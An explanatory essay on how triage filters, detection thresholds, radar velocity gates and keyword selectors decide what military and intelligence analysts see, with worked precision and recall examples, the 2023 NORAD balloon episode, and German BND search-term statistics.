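# How triage algorithms decide what military analysts see

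## How a machine filter decides what an analyst sees

A triage algorithm is software that scores incoming material and determines what people will look at, or in what order. Armed forces run it on drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted messages because their sensors collect far more than their analysts can examine. Analysts are the specialists who interpret this material and report on it to commanders. Hospitals, airports, law firms and newspapers have the same problem with scans, bags, documents and stories, and they also filter them, using software or plain rules.

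Military triage filters bear on the debate over meaningful human control of weapons, the demand that people keep real and informed authority over the use of force. What exactly this demand requires is still disputed. People can judge only the information that reaches them, so whoever chooses the filter and sets how strict it is also decides what others can judge.

### How much goes unseen

Published estimates of how much surveillance data people review come mostly from speeches, think tanks and advisory boards, and they measure different things. In 2008 the Intelligence Science Board, an advisory body to the US intelligence agencies, wrote about the whole Defense Department, without giving a figure, that "much of the collected data are never reviewed". In September 2013 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that analysts never view perhaps as much as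 95 percent of imagery, according to AIwire's *Think Tank to UK Military* (2013).

The best-known figure comes from *Data Flood* (2014), a study for the US Navy by the American research institute RAND, which reported that as little as 5 percent of the data from the Navy's surveillance platforms was reaching the analysts who needed it. This figure covers delivery and doesn't directly measure what analysts looked at once the data arrived. RAND put much of the blame on bandwidth. An analyst on shore with a fast connection could download a terabyte in four minutes, while an analyst on a ship needed about three days. Many files also had no tags, so analysts had to download large images to find out whether they were useful. Analysts told each other that they spent 80 percent of their time looking for the right data and 20 percent looking at it, and RAND's modelling gave some support to that split.

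In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (2021), Brendan Cook, a colonel in the Royal Canadian Air Force, cites the 5 percent figure without its original context. He gives it as the share of all surveillance data that analysts can access and doesn't mention the Navy or the slow satellite links.

Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran Project Maven (the Pentagon programme to apply machine learning to drone video), said in late 2017 that around 20 analysts working 24 hours managed to exploit only 6 to 12 percent of the output of one wide-area camera (Beinart, 2017, *Drones to Get New AI Algorithms Under Project Maven*). According to an undated interview about Maven on the website techyes, analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 percent of drone video before the project.

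General Glen VanHerck commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. In the Pentagon transcript *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), he tells reporters that about 98 percent of the data from the North Warning System, a network of air defence radars, had gone unanalysed. He meant the raw radar returns, before they are processed into the picture that the air defence sectors receive.

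Estimates of the share reviewed run from 2 percent to 12 percent, but they cover different sensors in different years and can't be meaningfully averaged. Most come from people who were arguing for more automation at the time. They do agree on the order of magnitude, which is probably as much as one can expect. Analysts may also see a larger share of the important material than of the total. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that around 60 percent of military drone video shows little more than the aircraft's journey to the place of interest, so an analyst loses very little by skipping that footage.

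RAND did not think hiring more analysts would solve the problem, at least for the Navy, which had no plans to add any. RAND's researchers built a model from a year of operational data and tested sharing tasks across regions, then worldwide, so that idle analysts could help busy ones. Both arrangements raised productivity, but the share of imagery that analysts interpreted in time still fell as more drones flew. Cook cites an estimate by Robert Cardillo, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that the agency, working as it then did, would need 8 million more analysts to get through the full-motion video it expected over the next 20 years. Much of the work was still manual as of January 2026. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), the agency's former director for analysis, writes that analysts still scan imagery and pick out objects by hand, and she wants machines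 to take over the first pass.

### From sensor to commander

Material is filtered out at several points on its way to a commander, some of them before any algorithm is applied. The first is the decision whether to collect. Each of the options that RAND compared for the Navy assumed that operators would switch sensors on only as needed, to save bandwidth and analysts' attention. The second is transmission. In the early 1990s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a radar that could track up to 150 aircraft at once and a computer, the Q-93, that processed information on aircraft entering United States airspace. The Air Force sent the computer only 50 of the radar's tracks to avoid overloading its memory, a hardware limit that dated from 1983.

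The remaining items go to a detector, a model that scores each one by how strongly it resembles the things engineers trained it to find. The software shows a person only the items that score above a detection threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, but Pierson notes that US intelligence has little doctrine for handling confidence scores.

At the 2021 briefing, VanHerck gave the example of software that learns how many cars are usually in a particular car park near a competitor's installation. When the count differs from the usual number by more than the parameters his staff set, the software sends an alert, which prompts someone to point a satellite at the car park for a closer look. The threshold in this case affects both what people are alerted to and where the next sensor points, so a change just under it produces neither an alert nor a closer look.

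Items that clear the threshold usually go into a list, with the highest-scoring or most urgent at the top, and analysts work down it until they run out of time. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) describes Project Maven's original plan for drone video, which three-person teams were then reviewing. Software would make the first pass, and the teams would spend more of their time confirming what it had highlighted. Cook describes this change as a promotion for the analysts, from sifting raw data to the higher-level task of responding to cues and alerts.

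The filter's output eventually reaches a commander, and sometimes a weapon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina in which software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers in the command post agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers were also going through satellite images themselves that evening, so they had some chance of noticing what the software had missed. People can do that with the images for one exercise, but not with the volumes described above.

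### One detector at two thresholds

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of moving the threshold. Suppose 100,000 video clips arrive and 100 of them contain a target. The prevalence, meaning the share of all material that is relevant, whether or not anyone finds it, is 0.1 percent. A detector scores every clip, and the staff can run it at a lower threshold (setting A) or a higher one (setting B).

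| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that analysts receive | 2,090 | 260 |
| Targets among those clips | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 200 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 23% |
| Missed detections | 10 | 40 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Clips in the discard pile | 97,910 | 99,740 |

A false alarm is an item that the software shows to a person but that turns out not to matter. A missed detection, or false negative, is an item that mattered but scored below the threshold, so nobody saw it. Precision is the share of the items passed on that matter, here 90 out of 2,090 or 60 out of 260. Recall is the share of all the items that matter that the filter passes on, here 90 or 60 out of 100. The discard pile is everything the filter did not pass on, whether the armed forces store it or delete it.

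Four percent looks like the mark of a bad detector. It isn't, particularly. At setting A the detector wrongly passes only 2 percent of the clips without a target, but there are 99,900 such clips, and 2 percent of them is about 2,000. Write $r$ for recall, $p$ for prevalence and $f$ for the share of empty clips that get through, and the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

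When $p$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless $f$ is tiny too. Anyone hunting for rare things lives with this. (It also makes overall accuracy a useless measure. Setting A classifies 98 percent of the clips correctly and setting B 99.8 percent, while a filter that passed nothing whatever would score 99.9.)

Moving from A to B cuts the number of clips analysts have to watch from 2,090 to 260. At two minutes a clip, that reduces the work from about seventy hours to under nine. False alarms fall by nine tenths. Nearly one alert in four is real, up from about one in twenty-three, so analysts will reasonably come to trust the software more, even though it now misses 40 targets instead of 10.

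The one visible number that gets worse is the count of confirmed targets, which falls from 90 to 60. This drop would reveal the problem if analysts knew there were 100 targets to find, but they don't. In real operations the true number changes from day to day, so 60 finds under the stricter setting look the same as 60 finds on a quieter day. Recall would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can compute it from the clips on the analysts' screens, because its denominator includes target clips that the filter removed.

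B may still be the right choice. The 1,830 clips that A passes and B drops contain 30 targets, or one in every 61, so an analyst using A spends about two more hours for each extra target. That may be too much if the targets are lorries that will drive past again tomorrow, but it is obviously worthwhile for a mobile missile launcher. Commanders are responsible for judging how much a missed target matters, yet that judgment can easily reach the system as a number in a settings file that no commander has ever seen.

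A staff shortage can have the same effect as a higher threshold. If the software stays at setting A, the list is sorted by score, and the analysts have nine hours, they will get through roughly the top 260 clips. These are the same clips that setting B would have passed, so the analysts will find the same 60 targets. At A, however, the other 1,830 clips remain in a queue, where an officer can count them and ask for more people. Raising the threshold to B removes the queue and, with it, the grounds for that request.

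The filter does far better than no filter. Analysts who watched a random 5 percent of the clips would spend about 167 hours on 5,000 clips and find about five targets, assuming, as the whole example generously does, that they recognise every target they see. With the filter at setting B, they find 60 in under nine hours. Real analysts do not choose clips at random, since they know where to look, but they would need a great deal of skill to close that gap. The argument for triage software is good, and an objection that ignores how analysts worked without it is weak.

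A filter changes how unwatched material looks to the people in charge. Without one, everyone knows that 95 percent of the video went unwatched. VanHerck said that Pathfinder, the machine-learning system that NORAD applied to its radar data, made it possible to assess 100 percent of that data. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to miss* (2021) quotes him earlier that year on data that used to be "left on the cutting room floor". The gain may well be real, but software does the assessing, and in the worked example it assesses all 100,000 clips at either setting. The 40 clips it wrongly drops at setting B now count as checked and empty instead of unchecked, so a commander has less reason to send anyone back to them.

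Analysts see every false alarm, and when they complain about the wasted time, an engineer adjusts the detector or raises the threshold. A missed detection goes unnoticed at the time, so nothing prompts anyone to correct it. Cook attributes this difficulty to opacity, arguing that when people cannot follow how a system reaches its conclusions, it is almost impossible for them to detect when it fails. Opacity is surely part of the problem, but a transparent system can have the same defect. The rule that held back aircraft tracks from the Q-93 was extremely simple, yet the person at the console still could not see the missing tracks.

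At the 2021 briefing, a reporter asked VanHerck whether machine-processed information might reinforce a commander's existing suspicions about an adversary. He replied that "humans still make all the decisions" and that machines only provide options. In the example, this is true at both settings, because a person accepts or rejects each clip that passes. For the 40 targets that setting B discards, the only human decision is the choice of threshold, which somebody made in advance for all 100,000 clips.

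## Radar speed filters and the balloons NORAD did not detect

Objects moving slower than a preset minimum speed don't appear on NORAD radar operators' screens. Few people outside air defence had heard of this filter before February 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon led General VanHerck to describe it to reporters.

VanHerck estimated that the balloon was up to 200 feet tall, with a payload about the size of a regional jet. He learned of it on 27 January, and NORAD's radars first detected it the next day near St. Matthew Island, Alaska, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023). The balloon showed no hostile intent, so he had no authority to attack it. It drifted over Yukon and British Columbia and then across the United States, until an F-22 shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

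Two days later reporters asked VanHerck about earlier flights. By then officials had disclosed that Chinese balloons had crossed the United States at least three times under President Trump and once early in President Biden's term. In the transcript, which the China scholar Andrew Erickson posted (Erickson, 2023, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*), VanHerck says "we did not detect those threats" and calls this a gap that NORAD has to figure out. Intelligence agencies had told NORAD about the balloons afterwards, based on other means of collection that he would not describe.

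Journalists identified some of those means. CNN's Bertrand and Lillis, in *US developed method to track China's spy balloon fleet within last year*, report that after a balloon crossed the country in 2021, analysts searched stored intelligence to see where its signals had appeared before. Good Morning America reported that a review of hundreds of reports of unexplained objects by military personnel also seems to have helped.

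Sensors or observers briefly picked up some of the Trump-era balloons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Chinese balloons were spotted near U.S. bases during Trump era*. Intelligence officials labelled them "unidentified aerial phenomena" and recognised them as balloons only later. Speed filters can't explain why officials misidentified objects that had been seen, so "did not detect" probably covers more than one kind of failure.

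### What the velocity gates removed

In a second briefing, on 12 February, VanHerck said that radars filter by speed and that operators can set "velocity gates" to remove slow clutter (Erickson, 2023, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). He said radars can also filter by altitude. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative American think tank, puts the speed range of the radars that cover the lower 48 states at 25 to 3,000 knots, and says a minimum speed removes cars, birds and weather, among other things.

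The actual minimum speed is not public. VanHerck spoke of "zero speed up to, say, 100" as an illustration. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general who had been NORAD's director of operations, offered a guess of 80 knots to Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues of PBS NewsHour. He also said the speed gate exists because unfiltered radar data can overwhelm the people reading it. NORAD was looking for bombers and cruise missiles that fly at hundreds of miles an hour, and an operator watching for those loses nothing by ignoring a flock of geese.

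In the earlier example with video clips, the algorithm scored the 40 missed targets for their resemblance to a target, and they scored too low. But the radar's speed gate tests only speed, so it rejects a balloon drifting on the wind as it would a goose, regardless of the balloon's size or what it carries.

VanHerck never claimed that the speed gates hid the four earlier balloons, and the evidence is mixed. Small objects return a weak radar signal at any speed. NORAD's radars also detected the large balloon on 28 January with the gates still at their old settings. By then VanHerck had known about it for a day and had discussed a plan to intercept it, so his testimony does not establish whether operators would have noticed it without prior warning.

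NORAD changed the settings after that detection. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2023), Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, told members of parliament on 17 February that his staff had gone back through the data and adjusted the filter to admit objects with a lower speed and a smaller radar signature. The change risked more false contacts, since radar can pick up birds or dust in the wind. Pelletier gave no figure for the extra tracks and said that NORAD would monitor them.

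The new settings probably account for the three shootdowns that followed. American fighters shot down an object over Alaska on 10 February, another over Yukon on the 11th and a third over Lake Huron on the 12th. Pelletier believed NORAD had never before fired on anything in American or Canadian airspace, and now it had done so four times in eight days. Even with the gates lowered, the Lake Huron object was hard to follow. On the evening of the 11th, fighters searched for a radar contact near the Montana border and found nothing, and then radar operators lost the contact. Some hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, and VanHerck thought it was likely the same object.

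On 16 February 2023, Biden said the intelligence agencies believed all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions (*Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects*). He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, only that the military was seeing more of them. John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, had made a similar point earlier, saying that setting the parameters to look for something makes finding it more likely (DefenseScoop, *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects*, 2023). A weather balloon manufacturer told PBS that about 300 balloons are over the United States on any given day.

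Clancy was not convinced. He told PBS that weather balloons soon come down, whereas NORAD had tracked some of these objects for days, which to him looked more like intelligence gathering. The wreckage might have settled the question, but on 17 February Major-General Paul Prévost told the Canadian committee that the US Coast Guard had given up searching Lake Huron and that the Yukon object had come down in mountains under a metre or more of snow.

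If the agencies were right, all three were false alarms for anyone hunting spy balloons. Melissa Dalton, the Pentagon official who briefed alongside VanHerck, defended the shootings partly on the grounds that the objects flew at altitudes where they might endanger airliners, and by that standard they were real finds. Either way, lowering the threshold used up more than operators' time. A false alarm in the clip example takes an analyst two minutes, while the response to the object over Lake Huron took fighters, tankers, a radar plane and two missiles, the first of which missed.

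### Why nobody had changed the gates earlier

Part of the US government already knew about the balloons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes a US Air Force report from April 2022, obtained by CNN, about a Chinese balloon that circled the globe in 2019 and drifted past Hawaii and across Florida. Officials briefed Congress on the balloon programme in August 2022. At the 12 February briefing, a *Financial Times* reporter asked why NORAD had waited another six months to adjust its radar speed filters.

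VanHerck replied that NORAD had not seen a need to change the speed filters until the new balloon drew its attention to how slowly balloons move. Dalton added that the August briefings had gone through intelligence channels, and that none of the earlier balloons had crossed the whole continental United States. Intelligence analysts had found the earlier balloons, but they did not control the radar filters, and their discovery did not lead to a change in the settings.

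NORAD learned of its false alarms more directly. VanHerck said that over the years it had scrambled fighters to investigate radar tracks, some of which it attributed to birds or weather and some of which it could not explain. After each flight, the crew could report what they had seen, even if they had seen nothing. When a balloon never appeared on a screen, NORAD had nothing to investigate and launched no fighters.

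This is one-sided feedback, in which people discover mistakes only among the items the filter selected. In the clip example, the stricter setting B discards 40 clips that contain a target and 99,700 that don't, and analysts can't tell the two groups apart because they see neither. Banks have the same problem with loans. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults only if it lends the money, so it learns which of its loans were bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

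Machine-learning researchers call the resulting data problem selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The paper's main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records can't directly show how accurate a model's predictions would have been for the people judges kept in jail.

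A method called contraction gets around this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, since their outcomes are all known. The model removes the riskiest of them until the share released matches that of a stricter judge, and the method then compares how many defendants in each group fail to appear. The comparison is fair only if the judges handle similar cases, and it can't cover release rates higher than the most lenient judge's.

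Verification bias is the equivalent problem in medicine. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive check for patients who test positive, but for few who test negative. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) showed how to correct for this. In an invented example, 1,000 people take a test. All 100 who test positive have a biopsy, and 80 of them are ill. Only 90 of the 900 who test negative have a biopsy, and 9 of those 90 are ill.

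Among patients with a biopsy, the test caught 80 of 89 cases, a recall of 90 percent (doctors call it sensitivity). But 9 in 90 is one in ten, and one in ten of all 900 negatives is 90 people. The test therefore caught about 80 cases out of 170, or 47 percent. With $T$ for the test result and $D$ for disease, the correction is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{P(T{+})\,P(D\mid T{+})}{P(T{+})\,P(D\mid T{+}) + P(T{-})\,P(D\mid T{-})}.$$

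The method assumes that doctors chose whom to check using only the test result and other recorded facts. If they picked patients who tested negative but looked ill, the estimate of one in ten is too high. The method also needs biopsies for at least some patients who tested negative. If nobody checks what a filter discards, there are no such cases, and the estimate of $P(D\mid T{-})$ is zero divided by zero.

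### Measuring and retraining on reviewed alerts

If the unit in the earlier example uses setting B for its 100,000 clips, analysts review 260 clips and label 60 of them as targets. An engineer who uses the labelled clips to measure the detector's recall will get 100 percent, because the detector passed all 60 labelled targets, but true recall is 60 percent. Analysts label only the clips that the detector passes, so this calculation gives 100 percent however many targets the detector misses.

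Running the looser setting A for a while would help estimate B's recall. A passes every clip that B passes plus 1,830 more, and analysts find 90 targets among all the clips A passes. Measured against those 90, B's recall is 67 percent, which is much closer to the true figure but still too high because A itself misses 10 targets.

The labels from B also make it easy to tighten the filter further. Suppose a slightly higher threshold would keep 58 of the 60 known targets and halve the false alarms to 100. This looks like an improvement, since measured recall falls only to 97 percent while precision rises from 23 to 37 percent. After the change, though, analysts see only 158 clips, the two lost targets stop appearing in new data, and measured recall returns to 100 percent. Ten such steps, each losing two more targets, would bring true recall down to 40 percent, yet no single step would appear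 to lose more than 5 percent of the known targets. The labels could never support lowering the threshold, because nobody has labelled the clips that a lower threshold would add.

Retraining the detector on the same labels can do more damage, depending on how the engineers label the 99,740 clips that nobody watched. The simplest choice is to label them all "empty", which is correct for 99.96 percent of them, but the errors are not spread evenly. Suppose the 100 targets are lorries, 55 in the open and 45 under camouflage netting, and setting B passed 52 of the open ones and 8 of the netted ones. The other 37 netted lorries are then labelled "empty" in the training data. If all 45 look alike to the model, it learns to give such a clip an 18 percent chance of holding a target, compared with 95 percent for a clip of a lorry in the open.

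The retrained detector gives netted lorries lower scores. If the last 8 still above the threshold drop below it, analysts will find 52 targets in the next batch of similar material, and the next training set will contain no correctly labelled netted lorries. Measured recall will still be perfect, at 52 out of 52.

Engineers can avoid this by leaving the unwatched clips out of the training data. The model then doesn't learn that clips of netted lorries are empty, and the 8 correct examples might even improve it. But 23 percent of the 260 clips it now learns from contain a target, compared with 0.1 percent of clips in the real stream. Its only examples of empty footage are the 200 clips that looked like targets. If the original detector never passed a certain type of target, the new one has no examples of it to learn from. The same would be true of a balloon that the gate removes every time.

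### What theory says about learning this way

Theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem since *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000). A learner accepts or rejects apples one at a time and finds out whether an apple was good only by accepting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Apple Tasting*, calculated how many mistakes even the best learner must expect over $T$ items in the worst case, assuming that some rule in a known family sorts every item correctly. Depending on the family, the number stays bounded, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or grows in proportion to $T$. If the learner also found out whether rejected items were good, only the bounded and proportional cases would occur.

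A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a million items arrive in 1,000 batches of 1,000. Items within a batch are identical, and at most one batch matters. A learner who hears about every mistake can reject everything until told otherwise, and makes at most one mistake. A learner with one-sided feedback has to inspect an item from every batch, which wastes up to 1,000 looks (the square root of a million), or skip some batches and risk missing all 1,000 items in the one that matters. So even a good policy here includes inspecting items the learner expects to be worthless, as law firms do when they check a random sample of the documents their software has set aside.

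*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2021) studies a common class of statistical models that learn only from the cases they accept. Without a correction for this skewed sample, such a model can fail to reach the best available rule. The paper's method tracks the model's uncertainty and, in effect, accepts some doubtful cases to learn their labels. The method has theoretical guarantees and outperformed several existing methods in the paper's experiments.

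Such guarantees generally rely on new cases resembling old ones, and an opponent has a strong incentive to make them different. Someone who learns a radar filter's approximate minimum speed can send something slower. When asked why China would use a balloon when it has satellites, Pelletier suggested that the Chinese may have expected it to escape detection.

### How a miss comes to light

Without deliberate checks, an armed force depends on something outside the filter to reveal a miss. A second sensor with different blind spots can do this. Signals analysts found the earlier balloons by their transmissions, which a speed gate does not affect. Witnesses can also reveal a miss, as could the service members whose reports of strange objects went into the review. Or people may notice the effects of what was missed, as when a woman or her doctor finds a cancer between two rounds of breast screening.

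The objects found this way are a poor sample of everything NORAD missed. A balloon that transmits nothing will not turn up in a search for signals, and a small drone that photographs a base at night and leaves may have no witnesses. The four earlier balloons are therefore a minimum count of the missed objects. When a CNN reporter asked on 12 February whether dozens or hundreds of other objects had crossed American airspace unnoticed, VanHerck said it was certainly possible and that he did not have the data to answer.

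Data that nobody looked at when it was collected can still be useful if it is kept. NORAD's Pathfinder software analyzes radar returns that the system would otherwise discard as clutter to avoid confusing the operator, as Lieutenant General Gregory Guillot explained in Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. In 2015 a postal worker landed a gyrocopter, a tiny open aircraft, on the lawn of the US Capitol after sensors failed to identify it. When NORAD later ran Pathfinder on the stored data, the software detected the gyrocopter, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021). This was easier than a live test because everybody already knew the aircraft was there and which day to check.

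## Keyword and identifier selectors in signals intelligence

NORAD could test Pathfinder on the gyrocopter flight because it still had the radar returns. Signals intelligence agencies, which intercept telephone calls, emails and other messages, keep a much smaller share of what passes their sensors. They compare the traffic with a list of selectors (keywords, telephone numbers, addresses and other search terms) and drop most of what doesn't match. They were filtering traffic by machine long before anyone trained a detector to find lorries in drone video.

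### The ECHELON Dictionary computers

One of the earliest publicly known systems is the Dictionary, a type of computer used in ECHELON, the network through which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand intercepted international communications. The journalist Duncan Campbell described it in a study that the European Parliament published without endorsing its views (Campbell, 1999, *The state of the art in Communications Intelligence (COMINT)*). A Dictionary computer held lists of names, subjects, addresses and telephone numbers that the partner agencies wanted. It compared incoming messages with the lists and forwarded any match to the agency that had asked for it.

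Campbell cites a 1991 British television programme about the Dictionary, a computer at a London office of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to the programme, GCHQ intercepted every telex that entered, left or passed through London, thousands a day, and the computer picked out keywords. Telexes were easy to search because they were already typed text. Finding a keyword in a telephone call required speech recognition, which computers of the time did badly, so the number dialled was a far more practical selector for calls.

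Governments said very little about ECHELON, so rumours spread. Campbell later complained in *Inside Echelon* that much of what others had written was exaggerated or wrong. The use of keyword sorting is better supported than most of these claims. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that "it's true that we use computers to sort through data by using keywords" (Telepolis, *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up*).

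A temporary committee of the European Parliament spent a year investigating the Echelon interception system. It found no formal proof that the system existed but considered its existence no longer in doubt (European Parliament, 2001, *Echelon interception system*). The committee's rapporteur, Schmid, thought the partners in the system could reach only a small proportion of cable and radio traffic and could analyse even less of it (Schmid, 2001, *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception*). In September 2001, Parliament adopted his resolution by 367 votes to 154 (European Parliament, 2001, *Echelon interception system*).

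### From the cable to the analyst's list at GCHQ

In March 2015, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), a committee of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, published official details of British practice. GCHQ first chooses which bearers to tap. A bearer is a communications link, such as one channel in an undersea fibre-optic cable, and GCHQ taps a very small percentage of those that make up the internet. Its systems then apply selection rules to the traffic on those bearers and collect a fraction of it. GCHQ runs further searches on the collected material, and analysts can see only what those searches find.

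GCHQ filters intercepted traffic in two ways. Across many bearers, it compares traffic with identifiers of known targets, such as a telephone number or an email address, and discards whatever doesn't match. On far fewer bearers, it applies looser rules that discard the traffic least likely to be useful and keep the rest for a time. Staff retrieve items from this retained material with queries that combine several criteria, and can't browse it at will.

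An identifier is a very precise selector. If GCHQ knows an arms dealer's email address, almost everything the address matches will concern that dealer. But it will not find a dealer GCHQ has never heard of, and a known dealer can escape it by opening a second account. The committee accepted that GCHQ needs broader searches because analysts have to find patterns and associations before they have a target to investigate. Broader searches return more irrelevant matches, and combining terms is the usual way to reduce them.

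Suppose 10 million messages cross a bearer and 50 of them matter. One term appears in 40 of the 50, and another appears in 30. Each also appears in 1 percent of all the other messages. If the two terms occur independently of each other, an analyst can choose between these searches:

| | First term alone | Both terms required | Either term accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages found | 40 | 24 | 46 |
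| Irrelevant messages found | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | about 199,000 |
| Precision | 0.04% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Recall | 80% | 48% | 92% |

Requiring both terms cuts the irrelevant matches by 99 percent, but it also loses 16 of the 40 relevant messages that the first term finds on its own. Query writers face the same trade-off with every word they add, separately for each query. Because messages aren't scored, there is no single threshold to raise or lower, and an overseer would have trouble finding one number that expresses how strict the system is.

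The searches still return more than people can read. Analysts receive the results as a list and, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee, rank the items themselves to decide which to open. They read a very small percentage of what GCHQ collects. GCHQ doesn't have the staff to examine even all the messages it knows belong to a target, so analysts rely on experience and a line or two about each item to choose.

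The searches find only messages that contain the terms their authors thought to include. They miss messages that use an unlisted code word or a language the author didn't consider. The committee compared the searches to a magnet that draws needles out of a haystack, which slightly overstates their ability, since a magnet attracts every steel needle, including those nobody knew were there.

Air force generals and defence think tanks describe the small share of sensor data that people see as a failing and ask for software to fix it. The British committee cited a similarly small share to reassure the public that GCHQ wasn't reading everybody's email. Both have a point, because watching footage of empty desert invades nobody's privacy, while reading a stranger's letters does harm even if they are dull. A signals agency therefore has a reason besides workload to drop material, and it can't treat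 the loss purely as a defect to be reduced.

### What the German figures measure

Germany publishes the most useful figures. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, may search international communications for terms connected with dangers listed in the G 10 law. The terms may be formal, such as telephone numbers, email and IP addresses or handset serial numbers, or they may concern content, such as the name of a piece of military equipment. This power covers traffic between Germany and other countries. The figures exclude the BND's interception of foreigners abroad, which a separate law governs.

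A panel of members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, reports on the searches every year. Its report for 2010 is the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes* (2012). In the field of international terrorism, the BND used 1,944 search terms in the first half of that year and 1,808 in the second. They matched 10,213,329 communications, of which the BND judged 29 relevant. Precision was therefore

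$$\frac{29}{10{,}213{,}329} \approx 0.0003\%,$$

or about one relevant item in every 352,000 matches. In the invented clip example, the looser setting managed one in 23.

Emails made up 10,208,525 of the matches. The 29 relevant items were 17 captures from web forums, 7 of metadata (data about a communication, such as who contacted whom) and 5 voice communications, with no category for the text of emails. Ignoring email would have left the BND with 4,804 matches. If none of the metadata came from emails, it would also have raised precision to about one relevant item in 166 matches without losing any known relevant item, so an engineer with only these figures would be tempted to do it.

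But the count of 29 depends on how well the BND sorted the 10 million emails, many of which were probably spam. At ten seconds an email, one person would need nearly 28,000 hours to look at them all. Software almost certainly discarded most of them before anyone looked, so some relevant emails may have matched a search term and still gone unread.

By the 2020s the numbers were far smaller. The Bundestag published the panel's report on 2021, and the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024) covers 2022. Both reports cover terrorism, arms proliferation and people smuggling together.

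| | 2010, terrorism only | 2021, three fields | 2022, three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms, both half-years added | 3,752 | 2,427 | 2,726 |
| Communications matched or captured | 10,213,329 | 691 | 543 |
| Published result | 29 judged relevant | 59 reports written | 22 reports written |

A term in use all year probably counts twice in the top row. The fall in the second row is too large for better search terms alone to explain, and the figures may not measure the same thing. For 2010 the panel counted communications that "qualified" through a search term, while for the later years it counted those the BND captured. Filters that now remove spam before the count would explain much of the difference.

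The panel's reports for 2021 and 2022 don't give the number of relevant communications, so the closest available measure of precision is the ratio of reports written to communications captured. This was 8.5 percent for 2021 and 4 percent for 2022. True precision would be higher if analysts wrote one report from several messages or found messages relevant without reporting on them, and lower if they wrote several reports from one message.

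The Bundesregierung's *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), which answers questions from members of the Left party, confirms that the government tells the panel twice a year how many communications proved useful. The government refused to publish the figures for 2022 and 2023, or to share them with parliament as a whole even in classified form. It argued that details of the intelligence services' capabilities would help their targets change how they communicate. This is a reasonable ground for hiding the search terms, just as NORAD doesn't publish its minimum radar speed, but a weaker one for hiding how many of 543 communications proved useful. The specific reason the government gave concerned only how the search terms are divided among fields, which was a separate question.

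Publishing the missing number would let outsiders calculate precision but not recall. The BND found 29 relevant communications about terrorism in 2010. If it missed another 29, recall was 50 percent, and if it missed 2,900, recall was 1 percent, but the published figures would be the same in both cases. The misses could include messages that contained no listed term, matches that nobody recognised as important, and anything relevant on links that the BND never tapped. German law lets the BND monitor at most 20 percent of the capacity of a transmission route in these searches.

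An agency could in principle estimate how many relevant messages its search terms miss by reading a random sample of the messages that matched none of them. But it would then be reading the messages of people whom no search term had pointed to, which the German rules exist to prevent. It would also learn very little. If 100 of 10 million unmatched messages were relevant, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 relevant messages on average, and about nine in ten such samples would contain none. Agencies mostly have to wait for outside evidence, such as the arrest of a smuggler whose telephone number was not on any list.

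### Who writes the terms and who approves them

BND staff propose the search terms but can't use them without approval. The interior ministry orders the surveillance, and the parliamentary panel must agree to the choice of communication routes. A separate body, the G 10 Commission, decides whether each order, including its search terms, is lawful and necessary. The panel appoints the commission's members, who are independent, meet monthly, and may inspect the services' files and data-processing programs. If the 2022 terms were spread evenly over the year, the commission had about 227 to consider at each meeting, besides its other cases.

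According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the commission must check that each search term is intended and suitable for investigating the danger named in the order. The term must not touch the core of private life. It also must not target particular connections, except abroad and then only if the BND can rule out that German citizens are being targeted. These conditions guard against excessive collection, and the commission has no corresponding duty to check whether the list catches too little.

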